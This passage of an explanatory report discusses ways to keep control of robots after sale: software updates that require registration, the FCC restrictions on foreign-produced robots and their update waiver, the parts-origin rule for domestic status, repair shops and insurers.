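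Software updates give the maker some control after the sale. It could send an update that requires owners to register, and robots that missed it would gradually lose support. In the United States, the FCC's bar on new foreign-produced robots may interfere with this. A waiver until at least January 2029 allows updates that fix vulnerabilities or keep robots compatible with other systems, according to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026), but a registration requirement might not count as either.

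Parts are a weaker point of control, since a motor or a camera could go into almost anything. The American rule looks at parts to decide where a robot comes from. According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, a robot counts as domestic only if it is made in a US factory and more than 65 percent of the cost of its components is American. A free Chinese model would presumably add nothing to the component cost, so an American robot could run on one and still qualify. Repair shops see the machine itself and could refuse to service one whose limits are missing, if a law or the maker's contract required it.

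Insurers can also refuse to cover a robot, whichever model it runs on and wherever its maker is based. A delivery firm that has to insure 200 robots before they can use the pavement would have to explain what controls them. But a workshop owner who privately removes the limits from a single humanoid may never apply for insurance.
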